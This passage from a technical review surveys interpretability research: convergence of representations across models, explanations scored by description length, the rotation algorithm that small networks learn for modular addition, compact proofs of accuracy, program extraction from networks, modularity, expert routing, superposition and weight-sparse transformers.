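Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the lists shared an average of 1.6 items out of ten. Two unrelated lists would share about 0.1 items, so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They propose several causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias narrows the choice further. They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together and things that do not. If every kind of data captures the same events without losing information, these networks all end up with the same measure of similarity, apart from a constant:

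similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) P(b))]

Two things that occur together eight times as often as chance would predict have a pointwise mutual information of 3 (in base 2). Huh and colleagues found that this statistic, computed from either text or images, arranges colours roughly as people perceive them. But their proof's main assumption is that text and images carry the same information, which is false for real data. Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech".

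*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence for convergence comes from coarse statistics, and that convergence is limited where small differences in meaning matter. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared models on millions of items instead of 1,024. With the larger collection, vision and language models agreed less on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours, while agreement between models of the same kind held steady. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. That is 10,000 items in a collection of a million, so these models agree about broad neighbourhoods but much less about which items are closest.

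*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measurements of similarity between models are inflated. Representations with more dimensions look more alike by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, the paper measured how high the scores were when the data was shuffled so that pictures and captions no longer corresponded. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models are therefore more similar to vision models in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

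There may be no reason to expect a network's internal distances to match from one training run to the next. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that for a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, whether they match depends on the training procedure. The network can stretch its internal code in any direction as long as its last layer undoes the stretch, so networks with identical outputs can have different internal distances.

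The most recent comparison, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), partly supports the original finding. It tested 21 language models, including newer ones. With detailed captions written by people, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, the correlation was 0.46. Agreement did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability.

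Scores on the better captions rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, while the language models have 1,536 to 5,120. If those 100 or so dimensions hold the concepts that models share, the common codebook could be small compared with the network. But they cover only what vision and language have in common, and a language model presumably needs many others for grammar, arithmetic and abstract ideas.

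Overlapping neighbours are also weak evidence about concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such measures may reflect spurious correlation rather than shared content, and that researchers should examine what a representation does in a task. Two models could group the same pictures together for different reasons. The comparisons also examine activations only at single layers, so they don't show whether two networks compute their groupings through the same steps. They give some reason to hope that broad labels such as "animal" or "vehicle" will fit many networks, but much less reason to expect that labels for finer distinctions will.

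### When a shorter graph has a shorter explanation

A compact graph might still need a long explanation if its parts correspond to nothing familiar. Gauderis and colleagues try to count both costs in bits. They use the two-part code again, with the cost of correcting the explanation as its second term:

total cost = complexity of the explanation + lost faithfulness

Since researchers can examine the model itself, Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. They also require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a tolerance. Calling a part "a mathematical function", for example, would be true but not detailed enough.

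Nobody can directly measure the complexity of an explanation for a human reader, so they put an upper limit on it:

complexity of the explanation ≤ representation cost + interpretation cost

It takes bits to write down the graph's wiring and the contents of its parts, and additional bits to relate those parts to concepts the reader already has. A reader whose concepts match the parts more closely needs fewer of these additional bits for the same graph.

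They calculate how many bits it takes to represent their classifier of animals and colours, a small linear model with 64 inputs. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or connection in the diagram.

| Version of the classifier | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large part | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Several parts, with the two tasks mixed | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
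| Several parts, with the two tasks separate | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

Separating the tasks removes one connection and eight weights, which saves 80 bits. The parts should be no harder to explain.

Shortening the graph reduces the combined length of the graph and its interpretation only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation. Suppose a change saves 500 bits in the graph but replaces a part that anyone would recognise as "French text" with two unfamiliar ones. If explaining them takes an extra 250 characters, or 2,000 bits at 8 bits per character, the combined length grows by 1,500 bits.

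Gauderis and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the code for graphs is comonotonic, meaning that whenever one graph's code is no longer than another's, its parts are no harder to interpret. The result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the practical question is whether anyone can design such a code. They suggest giving shorter codes to graphs that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical, in the hope that people find these easier to understand. The code in their worked example is not comonotonic.

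The suggestion rests on a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which is roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. The theorems do not depend on it. If the conjecture fails for some network, researchers using a code that really is comonotonic would find out, because they would find no shorter graph. If the code merely rewards sparsity, they would get no such warning and could end up with a short graph that nobody understands.

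### Concepts that people lack

Chess provides evidence that networks learn useful concepts that humans don't already have. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept the directions that were poorly represented in human games and that helped another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and did better on further positions of the same kind.

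Even the best human players lacked some of the concepts that AlphaZero used, but they could apparently learn at least part of them from examples. Each concept that people lack has to be added to the codebook. If teaching it takes 10,000 bits and each use then saves 200 bits, 50 uses make up for the added length. We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the ones that another network could not learn. The study also included only four players, so the typical size of the improvement is very uncertain.

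John Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing words are not enough for understanding AI systems, and recommended inventing new ones for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn more precisely. To demonstrate this, they trained new words that made a language model control the length of its answers or give more varied ones. This is good evidence that a word can be attached to a behaviour people already understand, but not that people can learn an entirely foreign concept. And if a network has millions of unfamiliar concepts, nobody will have time to learn them all, even if each one can be taught.

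A larger codebook also does not determine which signals a description should preserve, and one commenter on Rimsky's post called this the real question. It hardly matters for exact compression, because the original can always be recovered, but the best lossy summary depends on what one values, as a commenter on Wentworth's post observed.

Suppose the researcher adds some unusual inputs to the data for the block that calculates a + 10b, so that b has a variance of 1 on 1% of the data. The average variance of b rises to about 0.01, which is enough for b to account for half of the output variance, so the method would no longer treat it as negligible. This fix is easy, but only someone who already suspected that b matters would have a reason to try it. On the original data, the description "y = a" would still look 99% accurate.

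## What happens when a small network is explained completely?

A description of a network can look 99% accurate and still fail on inputs nobody tried. If the network is small enough, researchers can try every input. The best-studied trained network with a short description adds two numbers modulo 113, and it has only 12,769 possible inputs.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. It uses a whole number k, called a frequency, to represent the number a as ka/113 of a full turn. With w = 2πk/113, the calculation goes as follows.

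1. The embedding, which is the table that turns each token into a vector, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the last weights calculate the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct.

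Full turns don't change an angle, so the wrap-around needs no separate step. With k = 14, the number 70 becomes 76/113 of a turn and 80 becomes 103/113. They add up to 179/113, which is the same angle as 66/113, the angle for 37. That is the correct answer to 70 + 80 modulo 113.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer about 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

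This description is much shorter than a list of 226,000 weights. Besides the three steps, a reader needs to know which five of the 56 possible frequencies the network uses (about 22 bits) and how strongly each one counts. With only those five strengths fitted, the formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (113 for each input).

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation with ablations.

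| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Rises significantly |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies | Falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency each | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies | Falls by 50% |
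| Remove those ten directions | Rises above the loss from random guessing |

These results are about as good as ablation evidence gets. However, the loss falls in two of the tests because the formula leaves out parts of the network that were slightly harmful. The formula describes what makes the network work, but a complete description would also have to include those parts.

The short description also applies only to the finished network. The network trained on 30% of the possible sums and first memorised them. Over roughly the next 8,000 passes through the data, the rotation method formed gradually while the loss on unseen sums stayed high. Weight decay, a steady pressure toward smaller weights, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised.

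### One task, several algorithms

Rotation requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention makes possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59, but fixed the attention in one so that it could only average its inputs. That network also placed the numbers on circles, then used the midpoint between the two inputs.

All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and called rotation the Clock. The Pizza's score for an answer c is

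|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, and every answer gets nearly the same score. With only one circle left in place, the network got 32.8% of sums right. Using several circles fixes most of these errors, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

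On each isolated circle, the Pizza method's formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock method's. Networks with stronger attention were more likely to use the Clock method, though wider networks still used the Pizza method at higher levels of attention than narrower ones did.

Most networks did not fit either account neatly. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

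So the expression "(a+b)%59" describes the output of all these networks, but they don't all compute it by the same internal steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm at a more abstract level. Such a description can cover more networks, but it leaves out more of what each one does. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports rotation in an image generator too.

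### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Ablations test average performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this test works for mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method, and that it measures accuracy and simplicity together. The trade-off resembles the two-part code, but simplicity is measured in computing steps instead of bits.

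Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. To find the largest number, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The longest runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one relies on a property of attention which guarantees that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. The shortest strategies also rely on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size, and assume the worst case for everything else. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

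| Proof | Computing steps | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify two parts of the calculation | 2 million | 61.0% | 8,000 |
| Simplify those parts more crudely | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

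The last column counts the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation's structural claims are correct. Understanding the network reduces this count from a billion to a few thousand. But the dimensions that Gross and colleagues give imply that the network has only about 8,300 weights, so the best explanations were little or no shorter than the network itself. One obstacle was that the researchers knew what the copying step did but not how the weights implemented it, so they still had to multiply out the matrices.

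The proved accuracy also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the network. Among proofs of the same length that relied on attention depending only on size, the proved accuracy was higher for networks whose attention came closer to working that way.

### Small errors without a pattern

Most of the accuracy lost in the short proofs comes from small errors with no known structure. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so ignoring the other patterns should do almost no harm.

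But confirming that requires calculating the whole product, the computationally heavy step that a short proof is meant to avoid. The alternative is to simplify each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification leaves a small error, and without knowing how the errors combine, one has to assume the worst case.

Suppose 100 errors of 0.01 each have random signs. Their total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. If the same tenfold gap arises at each of four stages, the final worst-case error is 10,000 times the typical error. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

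They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't imply that one exists, because we would expect errors to mostly cancel by chance. If they are right, the problem probably gets worse with every layer, and it would affect even a network whose main algorithm is perfectly clear. One workaround they suggest is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

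### How the neurons double an angle

Gross's approach reveals a gap in the accounts of modular addition. Researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but confirmed the link by running the neurons on every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the MLP gets from one to the other in Pizza networks.

The midpoint of a and b lies at half their total angle, so the MLP has to double that angle. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own offset φ. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and the neuron's effect on the answers is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With s for half the total angle, the exact area over a full circle is

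∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the score the network needs, apart from the Pizza's distance factor. This one line replaces a table of what 512 neurons do on 3,481 inputs.

This account let Yip and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error across all inputs without running the network on every one, in time proportional to the number of weights. In their main example, the rectangles differed from the true area by 3 to 5%, but they could prove only that the difference was below 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. The rectangles are unevenly spaced, and the errors from neighbouring gaps partly cancel, but the researchers found no computationally efficient way to account for this.

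They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks that differed only in their random seed and training examples. In 100 of the 151, every neuron wrote the same frequency it read, as the explanation requires. Among those 100, the approximation was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

They also found that the Pizza account was incomplete. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the overall scores of a supposed Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly at double their main frequency, which helps in exactly the cases where the midpoint falls near the centre. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that would serve this purpose, but judged that they played no significant role in the final predictions. The circles' role was misjudged even though the network is one of the most closely studied in the field.

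### Turning networks into programs

All of this took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate it by extracting Python code from recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method has four stages.

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
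2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Check whether the hidden states fall into tight clusters that could represent bits, or onto a grid that could represent whole numbers.
4. Look for the simplest formulas that reproduce each step.

It produced fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. In the network that added binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry. The extracted program was the ordinary method of adding column by column.

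The extracted program was often readable only with the second stage. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the code extracted without it mixed five variables together with constants such as 198 and 483. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs are correct, but the first was more complicated because the network's weights were an arbitrary choice among equivalent ones.

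The method failed for two main reasons. In some networks, noise blurred the grid, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fitted. Other networks, such as those that found the most frequent number in a list, stored continuous quantities. The method also failed on the task of finding the largest number seen so far, which an obvious short program can do, so a failure doesn't show that no short description exists.

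*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction to small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of attention and MLP layers. The researchers first translate the network into a program with the same outputs. To do this, they must replace the steps that rescale the network's activations with fixed linear ones. They then delete every line they can without changing the predictions much.

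The translation lists each path through the network separately, so it grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616. Pruning reduced both to three lines. The pruned program attends equally to every character, which gives each character's share of the string, and outputs the character with the largest share. The drop from 16 million lines overstates the compression because the starting program is inflated, but it shows that extra layers need not make the final description longer.

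Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, all its predictions matched the network's. They recovered a faithful program for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network still worked on the longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no network did. For formal languages, such as matched brackets, they recovered one for 9 of the 14 on which networks still worked on longer inputs, and for none of the other three.

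This is good evidence that short descriptions are associated with methods that work beyond the training data. It is weaker evidence about the networks that failed, which might follow short programs that this technique cannot express. A 90% match also allows the program to be wrong on one input in ten, so it may miss rare behaviour.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses much smaller networks and a stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

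To judge whether a network is fully understood, ARC also counts bits of surprise. Every check in the explanation that could easily have come out differently adds to the total, as does any unexplained accuracy. The total should not exceed the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, the network has ten weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. Its calculation divides the plane of possible inputs into regions and is linear within each. It is always right in most regions, but in two it compares the numbers using coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,048, so it fails only when the numbers are nearly equal. Geometry then gives this error rate as 1/(2π × 2,048) in a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of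 inputs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the other regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation involved. But the method checks regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a network with three input numbers and 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimate roughly matched the result from sampling.

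The next network that ARC studied closely takes ten numbers, has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its 16 neurons can be interpreted. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum, if it does. Others track the largest number with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest.

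ARC could explain five neurons this way, but most of the other eleven are more densely connected. It used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99% accuracy, but this did not explain the trained network, because ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The trained network has only 16 neurons, which is probably too few for each of these quantities to have its own.

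Sampling is also hard to beat for a network this small. Running the network on ten thousand random inputs estimates its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and takes only about 30 million multiplications. An explanation that ignores small interactions between neurons could easily give a less accurate estimate.

ARC has beaten sampling on much larger networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate a wide network's average output without running it, and ARC has since launched a contest to improve on the method, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. Random weights contain no learned structure, however. For trained networks, one proposal in the paper is to treat the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. That distribution would be a compressed description of the network, and any part of the weights without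 a pattern would be treated as noise instead of being handled with worst-case assumptions.

### From small tasks to language models

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

| Task | Weights | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Second largest of two | 10 | Error rate calculated almost exactly |
| Second largest of three | 32 | Estimate about as good as sampling |
| Second largest of ten | 432 | Five of 16 neurons explained, no competitive estimate |
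| Largest of four | About 8,300 | 95% accuracy proved with a medium-length proof, 70% or less with short ones |
| Addition modulo 113 | About 226,000 | A formula with five frequencies explains 95% of the variance in the scores |

Part of the difference is in the standards. Nobody has shown that the modulo-113 formula would pass ARC's test. The tasks also differ. Modular addition treats every number alike, so one formula covers all cases, and the network has far more neurons than it needs. Language models have to fit an enormous number of skills and facts into limited space. In that respect they are more like the 432-weight network, though some are billions of times larger.

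Researchers also knew the right answer for each of these tasks, and usually knew an algorithm for finding it, but they know neither for predicting text.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Some evidence supports this. Their program for copying text without repeated characters finds the previous place where the current character appeared and copies the one that followed. Other researchers have found attention heads in language models, called induction heads, that do the same thing. The program explained nearly everything the small transformer did, but in a language model it is one of a great many components, and explaining it doesn't show how it interacts with the rest.

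## Are networks modular in their own neurons and weights, and can training make them so?

A circuit inside a language model is easier to explain if it has few connections to the rest of the model. The weights show how strongly the parts of a network are connected, so researchers can look for modules without knowing what any neuron does.

### Sorting neurons into groups

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node and every edge is as strong as the weight it stands for, ignoring the sign. A clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into a fixed number of groups and tries to keep the strong edges inside them. The score, called the normalised cut or n-cut, adds up one fraction for each group:

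weight of the edges that leave the group / total weight of the edges at the group's neurons

If the edges at a group's neurons have a total weight of 100, and 40 of that leads to other groups, the group adds 0.4 to the n-cut. (An edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end.) Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a group. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, so the algorithm may not find it.

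The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on small images, using dropout for some of the networks. They then pruned 90% of the weights and sorted the neurons into four groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer and sorted the neurons again.

| Images | Dropout | Weight leaving a group | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 50% | 51% |
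| Handwritten digits | Yes | 46% | 51% |
| Clothing | No | 47% | 50% |
| Clothing | Yes | 43% | 50% |
| Small photographs | No | 52% | 50% |
| Small photographs | Yes | 46% | 50% |

For untrained networks the figure was about 60%. Most of the trained networks were more modular than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so the effect is real, but it is small. Even in the best case, 43% of a group's connection weight leads outside the group, and nobody could understand such a group on its own. The paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

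The modularity that does exist seems to come from learning. Among networks trained on random images with random labels, those that failed to learn the labels were mostly no more modular than their shuffled versions, while those that memorised them were about as modular as the networks trained on images of clothing.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the method to larger, pretrained image classifiers and found them reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. They also built a task with two natural halves, in which the network saw two digits side by side and had to add them modulo 10. Networks trained on this task were more modular relative to their shuffled versions than networks trained on pairs of matching digits, which required no addition. But the share of weight that crossed between groups was no lower, so a task that splits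 neatly in two has only a weak effect on how the network is wired.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure, which they call clusterability:

C = sum of squared weights inside groups / sum of all squared weights

With two groups, a random division gives C = 0.5 and complete separation gives C = 1. The best grouping they found for a network trained on small photographs reached only 0.6, and they report similar results for the smallest Pythia model they tested, which has 70 million parameters. They describe the groups as highly enmeshed.

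### Training for separation

C changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can increase it. Golechha and colleagues divided a layer's neurons into four equal, arbitrary blocks and added a reward for high C to the training objective. A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with its blocks completely separated.

Separation also made circuits smaller. For each class of photograph, the team removed every connection the network could do without. The circuits left in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in the separated ones. The reward discouraged only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters, so most of the reduction must have come from changes in how the rest were organised.

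However, the blocks did not become more specialised. In one separated network, a single block was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but ordinary networks divided into blocks in the same way were just as specialised. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google language model, on chemistry questions, no block specialised in any category of question, with or without the reward, and the separated model performed worse.

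This result is not very surprising, because the reward penalises connections between blocks but doesn't favour putting related computations in the same block. In two of the language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, it covered only the MLP matrices, so the attention layers could still mix signals from different blocks. The noise-based training described earlier did produce channels that matched the task, but in tiny networks with cleanly separate outputs. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail.

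### Experts without a subject

A part can also count as a module if the network uses it only on some inputs, and many large language models have such parts by design. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. These models may use only 2 to 15% of their parameters on each token. If every expert handled one subject, such as medicine or poetry, we could label each one in a graph of the model with a single phrase.

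In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this on two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert in one late layer of each model, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They then generated a short description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics.

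If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features would fall into one topic, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but each expert still covers many unrelated topics.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might lead to this. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among several experts to do so. The method may exaggerate the mixing somewhat, because it assigned each feature to at most one expert even if several experts used it.

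Descriptions that listed several features predicted the router's choices better than descriptions based on individual tokens, scoring 0.49 versus 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b. So the routing isn't arbitrary, but describing it requires listing several features.

### Short lists of neurons

Single neurons may be more useful than commonly thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked the MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average values. About 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

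Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, which mixes all its neurons together. Measuring the neurons just before that mixing made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and better estimates of each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference in size.

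The team also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a strong effect and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions made sense. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activity altered the model's top answer.

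A graph also needs the connections between neurons. For verb agreement, Arora and colleagues looked for the important connections among the 1,000 most important neurons, and needed around 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A circuit for one kind of sentence also doesn't show what the same neurons do in other sentences.

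### Computing with overlapping features

Superposition is a reason to expect both the mixed experts and the dense connections, because a network can store overlapping features and also compute with them.

Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no features and 1,000 neurons. Each neuron reads a random tenth of the features, counts how many are present, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it is active only if at least two of its features are present. About ten neurons read both features in any given pair. If both features are present, all ten neurons are active. If only one is present, along with some unrelated feature, usually only about one of the ten is active. A later layer can tell the two cases apart by averaging the ten neurons.

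The same 1,000 neurons do this for all 50 million pairs, with occasional mistakes, as long as few features are present at once. Each neuron helps detect about half a million pairs. Its behaviour follows a simple rule, but no short phrase could describe what it detects.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) analyses constructions of this kind and proves that a deep network with d neurons per layer can imitate a sparse logic circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 neurons per layer, that is about 32,000 gates per layer.

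The number of gates per layer cannot be much higher than d², where d is the layer's width, because the weights hold too little information to specify more. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which hold 16 million bits at 16 bits each. In a circuit with M gates per layer, specifying each gate's two inputs takes about 2 log₂ M bits. The weights can therefore specify at most about 430,000 gates with freely chosen inputs. The limit on storage is much looser, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width, as Golechha and colleagues note.

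If a network works this way, its neurons are the wrong nodes for a short graph. Writing out 32,000 gates with two inputs each takes about 950,000 bits, compared with 16 million for the weights. The graph of gates has 32 times as many nodes as the layer has neurons, but its description is about 17 times shorter because it has so few edges. These figures leave out constants that could change them substantially, and the theorem shows only that trained networks could use such constructions.

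### Training with almost all the weights at zero

One alternative to untangling a finished network is to train one with enough neurons to give each computation its own and too few connections to mix them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) does this with small transformers trained on Python code. Each training step has two parts.

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
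2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the others to zero.

The share of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, and ends at about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Activations are limited less strictly, with at most a quarter allowed to be nonzero at each point.

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

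For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. With the weights fixed, they trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. A switched-off node stayed at its average value over the training data. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

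At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only a task's circuit, the model did very badly on that task.

The result of this comparison follows partly from how edges are counted. Every nonzero weight between two nodes in the circuit counts as an edge, and nearly all weights in a dense model are nonzero. If ten neurons each feed into the same ten others, that counts as 100 edges, even if only a few of those edges matter.

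When the total number of weights was fixed, leaving fewer of them nonzero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. This would be expected if superposition is the problem, since superposition is less necessary in a wider model.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

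The clearest example is the circuit for closing a string, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, a string often opens right after a bracket, and the model reads the bracket and the quotation mark as one token.

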